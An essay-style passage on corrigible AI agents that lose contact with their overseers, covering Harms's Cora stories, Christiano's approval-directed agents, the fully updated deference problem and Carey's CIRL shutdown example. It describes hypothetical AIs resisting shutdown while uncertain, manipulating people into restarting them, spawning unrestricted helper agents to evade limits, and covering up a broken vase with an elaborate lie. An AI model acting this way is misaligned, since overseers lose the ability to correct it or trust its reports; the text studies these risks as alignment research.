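Ordinary risk aversion could also produce this refusal. An agent that weighted losses more than one and a half times as heavily as gains would turn the bet down, though it might accept if the chance of success rose to 99 percent. Harms finds it plausible that a well-designed corrigible agent would instead reject the action because it lay outside what the agent had permission to do, without calculating the expected value. Such an agent would decline even at 99 percent, when the bet is worth +98 on average.

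As in the off-switch game with a broken link, the agent should ignore such favourable odds because they are its own estimate, which nobody has checked. The agent may also be wrong about how much the principal wants the result.

But when the agent's estimate is right, refusing a bet loses the principal an average of 20. Suppose a flawed agent has mistaken some certain losses of 100 for good bets, and the rest are worth +20, as it believes. Refusing them all is then better only if more than one in six are bad. If the hidden loss is 10,000, refusing is better once about one in 500 is bad. Harms's argument is therefore much stronger for something like self-copying, where a mistake could make the principal lose control of the AI, than for everyday decisions.

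Harms later added a story in which the refusal looks less attractive. Prince puts Cora in an automated security test in which she must break into a particular machine. The machine doesn't respond, possibly because Prince set the test up wrongly. Cora sees that she could get in through a second machine, which nobody told her to touch. She can't contact Prince. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he wanted to see whether she would find this solution. She also thinks that using it would probably do no harm. She still leaves the second machine alone and submits a report about her uncertainty.

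Harms lists this as a downside too. Cora probably disappoints Prince, and he doesn't get to see what she can do. But her report lets him repair the test or allow her to use the second machine, so in this case her caution leads to little more than a second run. If the opportunity could not come again, he would lose all of its value.

### Stopping at the wrong time

Suppose an AI is running a patient's ventilator when its principal disappears. Under Cora's default, it would keep going, because its order is to keep the patient breathing and it hasn't finished. An AI driving a car would bring it to a safe stop before shutting down. In a milder case from one of Harms's stories, Prince tells Cora to go into a coma while she is painting his car, and she worries about spilling the paint. She starts putting the brushes away while asking whether he wants her to stop immediately, and he lets her clean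 up first.

If Prince couldn't answer, Cora would have to decide for herself how much cleaning up to do. Harms holds that a corrigible agent should make sure that any irreversible disaster resulting from its action or inaction is one that an informed principal chose, so he doesn't treat inaction as automatically safe. Neither acting nor stopping meets this condition when every option is irreversible and the principal has chosen none of them, as when two patients need the one remaining ventilator. The AI's builders can make such cases rarer by arranging backups, in line with Carey and Everitt's condition that shutting down should do no net harm.

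An exception that lets the agent keep working when stopping would cause harm also gives it some room to put off dormancy. An AI that runs a hospital ward may always have a patient who would suffer if it stopped, and an AI with a subtle flaw might be too quick to decide that a patient would suffer.

Some orders, such as "Keep the greenhouse warm", have no natural end. An AI that must finish its order before going dormant would run the greenhouse indefinitely, with no principal to correct it. In a story by Harms, Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats without saying when to stop. After several hours she realises that he may have wanted only a few, so she asks him. If he were out of reach, stopping would be the safer guess because she could draw more cats later, but the plants would die if the greenhouse AI stopped.

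Harms lists tasks of indefinite scope and duration among the things that could break an agent's corrigibility. A principal can avoid this problem by setting an end date before leaving. Without one, a reasonable extension of the default would be for the AI to continue only the work it can't stop without causing irreversible harm. The greenhouse AI would keep heating its existing plants but wouldn't sow new ones.

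It is also hard to tell when a principal is missing. Harms says that Cora would go dormant after an extended period of unexplained absence, but he doesn't say how long, and the right length depends on how often the principal is normally in touch. Suppose a principal who is still there makes contact at random times, once a day on average, and the AI initially puts the chance that the principal is gone for good at 1 in 1,000. After about a week of silence, it is more likely than not that the principal is gone. If contact normally comes once a month, reaching that point takes about seven months, so the AI could work for most of a year without a principal before it had good reason to think the principal was gone.

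The right threshold for going dormant need not be even odds. Going dormant too early does little harm if the principal will be back on Monday and can wake the AI, but it does much more if the AI is maintaining a remote station that nobody will visit for years.

Long silences also make reversible actions less safe. Cora sometimes does small things nobody asked for, such as blowing out a candle in an empty room. She tells Prince what she did, and he can relight the candle, whereas he couldn't have recovered the wax if she had left it burning. If an agent makes one such change an hour for a year, its principal comes back to 8,760 reports. The principal could have reversed almost any of these changes on the day it happened, but by the end of the year later work may depend on them, and reading the reports would take weeks.

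### Useful work under old orders

One objection is that an agent with these habits won't accomplish much alone, because it won't use a better method it discovers on the way or start anything new when it has finished. Harms describes an extreme case in Liron Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a 2025 discussion with Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SleepyBot is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn itself off. Harms uses it to show that a very capable AI need not seek power, but he also calls it "extremely useless". An isolated agent that went dormant at every doubt would be nearly as useless.

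Harms replies that the agent's usefulness comes from the orders it already has. In one example, Prince tells Ink, an AI who resembles Cora but isn't corrigible, to draw cats. He then leaves the room and tells her to stay there and keep working. Ink follows him out to make sure he stays involved. Harms counts this as a failure of corrigibility, because an agent ordered to work unattended should do so.

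The orders can also be large. In one story, Prince tells Cora to build a computer-chip factory and copy herself to speed up the work. She resists at first, because a flaw in the copies could lead to far worse mistakes, but she obeys once she is sure he understands the risk. In the debate, Harms imagines telling an extremely powerful corrigible AI to cure cancer and then shut down. He says only that it might do this without killing everyone.

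Curing cancer is a finite task, so the AI would know when to stop. But it would involve thousands of decisions that no principal could list in advance, and many of the best methods might be unfamiliar. An AI that always chose the familiar method when it couldn't ask might never find the cure. If it instead read the order as permission to use unfamiliar methods, it would have to judge for itself how far that permission went. The reply therefore works best for jobs whose steps the principal can mostly foresee, such as doing the laundry. For less predictable jobs, the principal has to grant the AI more freedom before contact ends.

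Shapira suggested a simpler design, in which an AI works for one day and then pauses until someone restarts it. Harms objected that such an AI could build other AIs without the one-day limit, or manipulate people into restarting it each morning. Stopping on time does little good if the AI has already arranged for its plans to continue, so Cora's dormancy is reassuring mainly because of how she behaves before it.

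### Doubts about whether anyone can build Cora

Cora is fictional, so her good behaviour is no evidence that a real system would behave the same way. In an October 2025 interview that Robert Wilbin summarised, Harms himself called the approach "extremely dangerous" and said slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

Harms has also withdrawn the mathematics he first offered for it. He had proposed that an AI could become corrigible by maximising its principal's power. To define power, he picked a set of values at random and compared two cases. In the first, the principal acts as someone with those values would, and in the second, the principal acts on their own values. Power is how much better the first case turns out than the second, judged by the picked values. Harms expected maximising power to make an AI obedient, but the AI can also raise its score by making the second case terrible.

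For example, suppose there are only two sets of values, A and B, and that the principal's own values and the picked values are each equally likely to be A or B. Serving a set of values is worth 1 by that set and 0 by the other, while wrecking the world is worth −10 by both. An obedient AI serves whichever values the principal acts on. It gets 1 in the first case and an average of 0.5 in the second, for a score of 0.5.

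Suppose an AI knows the principal's own values, wrecks the world when the principal acts on them, and obeys otherwise. In the first case, the picked values match the principal's own half the time, so the average is (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. In the second case, the principal always acts on their own values, so the result is −10. The AI's score is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, far above the obedient AI's. Since real people mostly act on their own values, this AI would mostly wreck the world.

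Harms considered removing the second case and having the AI maximise only the first. That would take away the reward for wrecking things, but if the principal's words were ambiguous, the AI would be drawn toward whatever served most sets of values. Resources help with most goals, so Harms worried that the AI might accumulate power until the principal cleared up the ambiguity. Silence is even more ambiguous, so an AI built on the repaired formula might respond to it by gathering resources, whereas Cora would go dormant.

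Harms concluded that the formula was best kept as a cautionary tale. The stories don't depend on it, since he always meant corrigibility to work even when people understood it only loosely. But because the formula failed, Harms has no mathematical goal that would produce Cora's behaviour.

Gillen agrees that corrigibility would be good to have. In Shapira's debate, he argues that fixed rules of behaviour are hard to write in advance because they have to exclude every bad outcome without hindering useful work. An AI trying to get better at its goal may also try to modify itself to remove them. Harms hopes to avoid this by training the AI toward the single idea behind Cora's habits, so that it would have no separate rule about silence to remove. He and Gillen disagree mainly about whether training can do that.

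Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares making an AI corrigible to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix every fault that appears on the lake, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers likewise test an AI while it has little control over its situation and has learned little on its own. Gillen thinks that fixing the faults they can see will quickly stop helping, and that the AI's corrigibility will almost certainly not survive the change in conditions.

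Losing contact may be a change of this kind. One of Gillen's examples is a desire that people don't know they have because they have never been able to satisfy it. Similarly, an AI that has always had a principal within reach might never have thought about what it would do without one. Developers who read its reasoning during testing would then find nothing worrying, and the AI could honestly tell them that it had no plans for losing contact.

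In the comments on Gillen's essay, a reader asked why an AI couldn't notice the first signs of a problem and report them while it still wanted help. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, but thinks many such changes are quick. Even a prompt report may go unread if the AI is out of contact. Harms has described a safeguard that needs no communication link, in which one part of the AI notices that another part is thinking about how to subvert the principal, leaves a note for the developers and shuts the system down. He says it isn't guaranteed to work. It also fails if the change in conditions affects the monitoring part.

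Gillen writes mostly about AIs that have carried out major research projects and redesigned themselves along the way. His argument is weaker for a system that cannot modify itself and has to finish a familiar job over a weekend. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who largely accepts Gillen's argument, still thinks that roughly human-level AI could be very useful before it meets conditions that reveal its flaws. An AI that follows Cora's default for a few days of routine work might not meet those conditions, though it probably would if it spent years alone, learning as it went.

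## Acting on a prediction of what the principal would want

Under Harms's default, an agent gives up most of the good ideas it has while out of contact with its principal. It could instead keep working by estimating what its principal would say about each possible action. People often do this at work, for example when a supplier wants an answer while the boss is on a flight. The agent gets more done this way, but nobody can check its estimates until contact returns.

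### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an early version of this approach in 2014. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. When playing chess, the agent may pass over a brilliant move if it expects the overseer to miss the move's merit.

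In one variant, the agent learns from actions that the overseer occasionally rates. It then picks the action it expects the overseer would rate highest if they rated it. The agent doesn't need to wait for a rating before it acts, so it can keep working without new ratings if it loses contact with the overseer.

The old ratings then have to cover every situation the agent meets. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. If its overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. It takes a detour only if the ratings reflect how bad a mistake would be, for example with 0.999 for a detour, 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collapse. Without a working link, the agent can't ask about the bridge and has to rely on ratings that its principal may have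 given without bridges in mind.

In *Act-based agents*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano groups this design with agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that do what the user would prefer. All of these "act-based" agents follow the user's short-term preferences about their next action and pursue no distant outcome of their own. A recent training method called MONA has a similar aim. It trains a system to choose actions that humans judge to be good, without optimising for each action's later consequences, as David Lindner of Google DeepMind describes in an interview with Filan (2025).

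### Why such an agent might stay correctable

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) argues that act-based agents will be corrigible if their principals want them to be. Almost everyone wants a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and nobody wants it to lie to them. An agent that predicts its principal's preferences will predict these too, and it will turn off because its principal prefers that. Christiano thinks the prediction is easy, since an agent considering an action because it would mislead the principal should be able to guess that the principal would object.

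The same reasoning applies when nobody is watching, provided the agent goes by the rating it predicts now rather than the rating it will eventually receive. An agent that wanted to receive high ratings could get them by deceiving its overseer. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) illustrates the difference with a man called Alex. (IDA is a training method of Christiano's that the post rejects.) Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex judges the plan by imagining what Hugh would think of it now, and he imagines that Hugh would be appalled. This can restrain Alex even if Hugh is dead, although other motives might still outweigh it.

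Christiano doesn't think the agent's model of its principal has to be very accurate. He describes the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. An agent with only a rough idea of what people want will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and it will know that the user wants it to understand them better. Small errors should therefore shrink over time. An isolated agent can still avoid manipulating people, but it can't ask them questions or learn from their answers, so it could repeat the same mistake for a month even if it is willing to accept correction.

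### A rough notion of control

Christiano has also argued that designers may not need an exact definition of keeping humans in control. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It could tell the owner, clear up the pieces and say nothing, make a weak attempt to hide the breakage, or buy an identical vase and keep up an elaborate lie. The owner rates honesty well, silence worse, and the weak attempt worse still. The elaborate lie gets the best rating because the owner never notices anything wrong.

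Humans try to regain information and control when something goes slightly wrong. An AI that drifts slightly from honesty is therefore worse off, and it would have to drift much further before dishonesty benefited it. Christiano thinks a human-level understanding of what it means to be "in control" may be enough to get useful corrigibility from a system far more capable than people.

This argument depends on contact between the owner and the AI. If the owner can't reach the AI for a month, the AI has that long to improve a clumsy cover-up, and the owner can't regain control in the meantime. An approval-directed agent would still predict the owner's annoyance, but only as well as it learned to before contact ended. Christiano himself doubts that anyone can turn the argument into a robust training method.

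He gives a similar example in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). If an AI is trying to win him over to some belief, he can ask what it is trying to achieve and then tell it to stop. The AI would have to lie to evade the question, and further questions might expose the lie. He can't do any of this while the AI is out of reach.

### Value learning and instruction-following

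A value learner estimates what its principal cares about, usually as a set of possible goals with a probability for each, and acts to serve those goals. The robot in the off-switch game is a simple example. When a value learner can't ask its principal, it can still use those probabilities to compare its options. If it expects contact to return, it also has a reason to put off choices that would serve some of the possible goals well and others badly, since the principal could later tell it which option to take.

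Christiano worries about agents that share their principal's long-term values and accept correction only because it serves those values. If the agent's estimate of the values is slightly off, it may see a correction as an obstacle to what the principal really wants. He expects such errors to be common. His proposal tries to avoid the problem by treating the principal's wish to be able to correct the agent as a preference in its own right.

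Instruction-following requires less knowledge of values. In Seth Herd's version, "do what I mean and check", the AI works out what its principal meant by an instruction and checks with the principal before acting on a doubtful or consequential interpretation. Joe Carlsmith also argues for aiming at AIs that follow instructions safely. An AI that pursues its own vision of the future without accepting correction needs values that are almost exactly right. Carlsmith thinks there is more room for error with an AI that follows instructions, because it mainly has to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown.

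An AI can refuse to resist shutdown without anyone's help, so losing the link doesn't directly remove that protection, but the AI can no longer check with its principal. When an instruction has two plausible meanings, it has to hold off, much as Cora would, or act on the meaning its principal more probably intended. Herd's proposal therefore still needs a default for when the principal can't answer. Carlsmith also concedes that if an AI's motives are strange, people will find it hard to predict how those motives apply in an unfamiliar situation.

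### Predictions that nobody tests

An agent that can communicate with its principal tends to find out when its predictions are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a corrigible AI that decides to cover the universe in paperclips and first asks whether people want that. Everyone screams, and it realises that it should change its strategy. An isolated agent with the same idea would have to predict people's reaction using the same model of humans that produced the idea.

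In the Arbital comments on *Act-based agents*, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI that studies people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the details wrong, and kill its users because its version of the theory implies that it should. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction, since people don't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. Ryan Carey, who later worked on shutdown instructability, comments that Christiano's optimism seems right for the sorts of actions people usually take. But an agent that searches widely for the highest-rated action may find strange ones that its model rates far too highly.

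An agent that considers more actions is more likely to pick a harmful one it has overrated. Suppose one possible action in 10,000 is harmful but mistakenly rated above every sensible option. An agent that considers ten actions has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such an action, while an agent that considers 100,000 almost certainly will. A designer could limit how many options the agent considers when nobody can check its choice, though it would then miss some good ones too.

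Isolation also makes the predictions less accurate over time, because the agent and its principal learn different things. The agent may discover something that would change its principal's mind. It then has to decide whether to predict what the principal would say now or after learning the same thing. Christiano is wary of basing an agent on what someone would think after very long reflection, because the reflection might change that person's priorities. He prefers to ask what they would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. But a few hours may not be enough to absorb what the agent has learned in a month.

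Meanwhile, the principal may change. Armstrong describes a valet helping a billionaire write his will. The billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. It isn't clear whether the valet should serve the present man, the past one or the imagined one. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, asks whether an AI should be corrigible to the user it started with or to the current user. Christiano answers the current user, but an isolated agent knows only the user it had when contact ended.

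Wei Dai worries that small errors in an AI's understanding of how people want their values to develop could compound. Something similar can happen within a single task. If an agent makes one decision a day, each building on the last, it may reach an outcome the principal would have rejected at the start, even if the principal would have approved each step given the previous one.

### Fully updated deference

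An agent may also trust its estimate so much that it sees no benefit in correction. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, usually associated with Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI thinks its principal has one of three goals, and it starts to pursue the first. It sees the programmers walking toward the shutdown button, concludes that it chose the wrong goal, and now thinks the other two are equally likely.

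Suppose a compromise between those two goals would score 4 on either one. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue the true goal themselves, less skilfully than the AI could, and score 6. Shutting down beats compromising, so if these were the only options, uncertainty would seem to make the AI corrigible. But the AI can also avoid shutdown, watch the humans until it knows which goal is theirs, and then pursue that goal and score 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

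Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't keep the AI deferring to humans. The AI defers only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the true goal, and if it does, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If the AI decides that some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it maximises the probability-weighted average of the remaining goals, as if it had a single fixed goal.

An isolated agent can reach that point quickly. It can't watch its principal, so once it has studied whatever records it has, it has nothing left to learn from. It may keep its options open if it expects contact to return, but otherwise it will behave like an agent whose goal nobody can change.

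Some defenders of value learning reply that the problem lies in giving the AI a good enough set of possible goals to start with, not in deference. If the true goal is in that set and the AI reasons well, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would make things worse for its principal. That is a fair reply to the example, but people want a shutdown button mainly in case they have got the set wrong. Christiano accepts that an AI's uncertainty about values doesn't remove the need to get value learning right. He still finds it plausible that an agent could learn its principal's short-term preferences, including the preference for control, well enough to make the problem small.

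### A mistake in the model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the set of goals an AI considers possible is wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal model in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. In Carey's example, the AI can choose a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. The AI has the right formula in 90 percent of cases. In the other 10 percent, a sign error by the programmers makes the AI believe the gamble is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

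The faulty AI always gambles, because it expects gambling to yield more than 1 whatever θ is. An instruction from the human can only give it information about θ, so no instruction changes its choice. In 5 percent of cases the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores a shutdown order for the same reason.

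Carey then considers an AI whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. The human can order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the AI gambles anyway. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order takes effect, the faulty AI does so, and the loss returns.

The shutdown order also has to arrive. A faulty AI that nobody stops gets an average of (2 − 50)/2 = −24. If the first instruction gets through but the shutdown order fails to arrive with probability *f*, the average over all cases is 0.9 − 2.4*f*. This is negative when *f* exceeds 37.5 percent, and it is −1.5 when there is no way to send the order.

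A well-designed learner might begin to doubt its model of the principal if the principal keeps surprising it, but this can't happen once contact ends. Carey discusses a related proposal in which the AI obeys the human for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts what the human asked for. A principal could run this check before contact ends, but it would find only the errors that show up in those steps. Carey argues more generally that an AI protected against some errors can still disobey because of others.

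### A month alone in a laboratory

Suppose a research agent runs an automated laboratory that will be out of contact for 30 days. Its orders are to test 60 battery electrolytes, two a day. On day 10, with 40 still to test, it notices that a contaminated sample is lasting far longer than the others, and it suspects the contaminant would make a valuable additive. Investigating properly would take ten days and use up the laboratory's only stock of a rare salt.

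An agent that follows Harms's default stores the sample, notes what it saw and goes back to the list. On day 30 its principal receives 60 results, a promising lead and all the salt. The principal loses up to 20 days' head start on the additive, and more if the sample decays in storage.

An agent that acts on predicted approval predicts what its principal would say about switching. Suppose each postponed test loses the principal 1 unit of value, and a head start on the additive is worth 40 if the principal wants it and nothing otherwise. Investigating the additive would postpone 20 tests. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the principal would want the additive, it expects switching to gain 0.8 × 40 − 20 = 12. If the true chance is 30 percent, switching loses 8 on average. Either way, the laboratory can run the postponed tests later.

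The agent can't get the salt back. Suppose the principal promised the salt to another team on day 5, and losing it would do harm valued at 400. The agent can't know about the promise and puts the chance of something like it at 1 percent, which lowers the expected gain by only 4. It reasons sensibly from what it knows and goes ahead, but does far more harm than the additive could make up for.

| | Follows orders and stops | Acts on predicted approval |
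|---|---|---|
| Planned tests done by day 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Work on the additive | A stored sample and a note | Ten days of experiments |
| Main gain | Predictable results | A head start, if the principal wants it |
| What the principal can't undo | Lost time, and the lead if the sample decays | The use of the salt, if the agent uses it |

The idea itself may be the hardest thing for the agent to judge. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* points out that a learned stand-in for a supervisor has only the supervisor's knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan built on concepts the supervisor has never encountered. The principal may have no opinion about this additive for the agent to predict. The agent could more easily predict what the principal thinks about spending ten days on a hunch or using up the last of a material, and those predictions might lead it to run a few small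 experiments and leave the salt alone. Christiano expects a good agent to be similarly conservative about irreversible commitments. Such an agent would behave much like one following Harms's default, apart from some postponed tests.

### Whether the agent is still corrigible

Christiano would call such an agent corrigible. He uses the word broadly, for AI that helps people stay informed, keep control of their resources, and find and correct its mistakes. An agent that predicts its principal's wishes would try to do all of this during the month and would accept new instructions afterward. Following orders also takes some prediction. The instruction "Test these 60 electrolytes" doesn't cover contaminated samples, so even Cora would have to guess what her principal wanted done with one.

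Harms, unlike Christiano, doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and thinks developers have to aim at it directly. Christiano also defines a short-term preference as what the principal would want to happen next after thinking it over at length. An agent built on that definition could refuse an actual instruction because it believes the principal would reject the instruction on reflection, and it would then be acting on its own theory of the principal. Armstrong argues that once an AI has worked out human values, corrigibility adds little, which suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how good that theory is. While the agent is isolated, nobody can tell whether it is serving a mistaken estimate of its principal's wishes or values of its own.

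The two are easier to tell apart on day 30 if the principal says to drop the additive. An agent that drops it has remained corrigible, even if it guessed wrongly all month, but one that keeps using it because it thinks the principal would agree after more thought has not. A principal can test this before contact ends by giving a few orders that contradict the agent's predictions and seeing whether it follows them. However, an agent that obeys in a short trial may not still obey after a month of learning alone.

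## Instructions and limits set before contact is lost

The laboratory agent would have spared most of the salt if its principal had also ordered it to use no more than a tenth of it on anything outside the list. Such an order is a standing instruction, which a principal gives in advance for stated circumstances and the agent can follow without further contact. Standing instructions let the principal exercise some control before the link fails, but they shift some of the guessing from the agent to the principal.

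### Orders for a month alone

Suppose the principal leaves the laboratory agent with five orders:

1. Test the 60 electrolytes on the list, two a day.
2. If something unexpected looks valuable, spend up to three days and a tenth of the rare salt on it.
3. Don't buy materials, change the safety settings or start other agents.
4. If contact doesn't return on day 30, finish the tests already running and start no new ones.
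5. On day 35, stop everything except the ventilation, unless the principal has renewed these orders.

When the contaminated sample turns up on day 10, the agent can investigate it for three days. This postpones six tests instead of 20, and three days may be enough to show whether the additive deserves more work. The principal has already approved this, so the agent doesn't have to predict whether they would.

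The salt limit also reduces the harm from the principal's promise to the other team. The principal could set the limit without foreseeing that promise, just by knowing that nobody could replace the salt and that someone might want it. The other team may still end up a tenth short, but that probably matters much less than getting nothing.

A limit like this will sometimes block something the principal would have wanted. If the decisive experiment needs a fifth of the salt, the agent can't run it. The principal could add an exception for sufficiently important experiments, but the agent would then have to predict which experiments the principal would consider important enough, and the limit was meant to avoid such predictions.

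Without the ban on starting other agents, the agent could get around its other limits by handing the additive to a helper with no salt limit and no end date. Harms had a similar worry that an AI that pauses after one day might build other AIs that don't.

All five orders depend on the agent's willingness to follow them, and the faulty AI in Carey's example would ignore any that conflicted with its goal. A principal who doubted the agent's willingness could lock nine tenths of the salt in a cabinet that the laboratory's robot arms can't open. The lock would stop even an incorrigible agent, at least until the agent found a way around it. But it would also stop an agent from rescuing the locked salt if the building caught fire.

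### How much to leave to the agent

Economists have studied a similar problem with human employees, which Bengt Holmström posed in work from 1977 and 1984. A principal has to rely on an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different, and the principal cannot use pay to align their goals. The principal therefore decides which actions are permitted and lets the agent choose among them.

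In a simple version, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the month that the laboratory should spend on unexpected findings. Every value is equally likely. Only the agent sees the right value, but the agent prefers a value higher by *b*. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the right one.

| What the principal permits | Average loss | Average loss if *b* = 0.1 |
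|---|---|---|
| A fixed order of one half | 1/12 | 0.0833 |
| Anything | *b*<sup>2</sup> | 0.0100 |
| Anything up to 1 − *b* | *b*<sup>2</sup> − (4/3)*b*<sup>3</sup> | about 0.0087 |

With full discretion, the agent always overshoots by *b*, so the loss is always *b*<sup>2</sup>. A cap of 1 − *b* changes nothing while the right value is below 1 − 2*b*, because the agent can still have what it wants. When the right value is higher, the agent chooses the cap. The right values in these cases run from 1 − 2*b* to 1, with the cap exactly in the middle, so the error is somewhere between 0 and *b* and the squared error averages *b*<sup>2</sup>/3. These cases make up a fraction 2*b* of the total, which gives

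(1 − 2*b*) × *b*<sup>2</sup> + 2*b* × *b*<sup>2</sup>/3 = *b*<sup>2</sup> − (4/3)*b*<sup>3</sup>

Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved this case in 1991. A cap is the best available rule when *b* is below one half. At one half, the best cap is one half and the agent always chooses it, so the cap has the same effect as a fixed order.

With *b* = 0.1, replacing a fixed order with full discretion removes 88 percent of the loss, and adding the cap removes about 13 percent of what remains. Most of the benefit comes from letting the agent act on what it can see, so a principal who leaves a well-understood agent with rigid orders out of general caution gives up a lot.

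Wouter Dessein asked in 2002 whether the principal should instead keep the decision and listen to the agent's report. An agent that wants a higher number will exaggerate, and a principal who expects this learns only roughly what the agent knows. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative believable report is whether the right value is above or below 0.3. Acting on that report leaves an average loss of about 0.031, three times the loss under full discretion. If the agent honestly reported the right value, the loss would be zero. A working link is therefore worth much more when the agent reports honestly, and honest reporting is part of what corrigibility is supposed to provide.

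The principal must know *b* to calculate the cap. Suppose the principal sets the cap at 0.9, expecting a bias of 0.1, but the real bias is 0.4. The average loss is then about 0.102, which is worse than under a fixed order. If the agent instead prefers a value 0.1 too low, it never reaches the cap, so the cap has no effect. A principal who knows that the bias is 0.1 in size, but not its direction, can permit any value from 0.1 to 0.9. For a bias in either direction, one limit restrains the agent, the other has no effect, and the average loss is again about 0.0087.

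The model also assumes that the agent differs from its principal in only one way. An AI with a wrong goal may not lean consistently toward more or less of anything. In the worst case, it picks whichever permitted action is furthest from the right one:

| Permitted range | Agent with a bias of 0.1 | Agent that picks the worst permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.143 |
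| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.443 |

A principal does better with the wide range than the narrow one if the chance of having the worst kind of agent is, in the principal's view, less than about 11 percent. That figure assumes a scale on which no single error can lose more than 1. If the wide range includes an action that would burn down the laboratory, a much smaller chance of having such an agent is enough to justify the narrow range. So it makes sense to give an agent broad discretion over the order of its experiments and almost none over the safety settings.

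The bias may also grow after contact ends. If Gillen is right that an AI's motives can change as it learns on its own, a cap that suited the agent when the principal left may be too loose a year later. Narrowing the permitted range on a schedule would help, but it would also make the agent less useful the longer it is alone.

### Driving on Mars

Space agencies have long controlled distant machines by sending orders in advance. Their record shows how much a principal can arrange beforehand for a machine it can't reach in time. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would accept correction, because most of these machines have run ordinary programs with no goals of their own.

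The basic tool is the command sequence, a list of commands that a team on Earth writes, checks and transmits for the spacecraft to carry out later by itself. The team can test the whole list before sending any of it.

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, too far for anyone to steer a rover live. For 28 years, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers have instead studied the terrain and the rover's condition, sketched a route as a series of waypoints, and sent the plan to the rover to execute. At each waypoint, the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Drivers usually put waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards.

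Perseverance's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it can use only what the rover sees and can't plan far ahead. The rover can decide which side of a boulder to pass, while people on Earth set the destination and general route. In the economists' model, this is a narrow permitted range around a fixed order.

In December 2025, an AI planned part of Perseverance's route for the first time. The laboratory, working with the AI company Anthropic, gave the company's Claude models orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and generated a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

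People checked the plans before the rover received them. The engineering team ran the commands through a virtual replica of Perseverance and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the laboratory's engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed sand ripples more clearly on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. The laboratory's announcement describes a route made without the input of human route planners, which seems true of Claude's draft but not of the final version.

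The drives are therefore evidence about AI planning under human review. Claude did its planning on Earth, where engineers could reject anything it proposed. The rover followed instructions that the engineers had already approved, so Claude was not in charge of it while it was out of their reach.

The review matters because mistakes on Mars can be permanent. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. According to Anthropic, a signal takes about 20 minutes each way. Perseverance's drive on 10 December took two and a half hours. At its average speed on that drive, the rover would travel about 66 metres in the 40 minutes needed for an image to reach Earth and an immediate order to stop to come back. Most sand traps are much closer than that when a rover's cameras first show them clearly.

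Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, says the engineers expect AI to halve the time they spend planning routes. The saving is safe only if the review remains as thorough. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, looks forward to AI tools that help rovers handle drives of a kilometre or more while keeping the operators' workload low. A longer plan gives reviewers more to check and the rover more time to act on any mistake they miss.

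### What a spacecraft does with silence

No command sequence covers every possible fault, so spacecraft also carry fallback programs. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault typically enters safe mode, in which it suspends its scientific work, maintains its power and a tolerable temperature, tries to keep an antenna usable, and waits for commands. This resembles dormancy, except that the spacecraft still does the few things it needs to survive.

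Safe mode makes stopping nearly harmless, as Carey and Everitt's caution condition requires, but only if the spacecraft can safely wait. One that stops halfway through an engine burn to enter orbit may fly past the planet for good, so engineers tend to have a spacecraft continue the burn through most faults. The right default depends on what the machine is doing when the trouble starts. Engineers can usually work out the default years ahead for a planned burn, but this would be much harder for an AI agent with a broad job.

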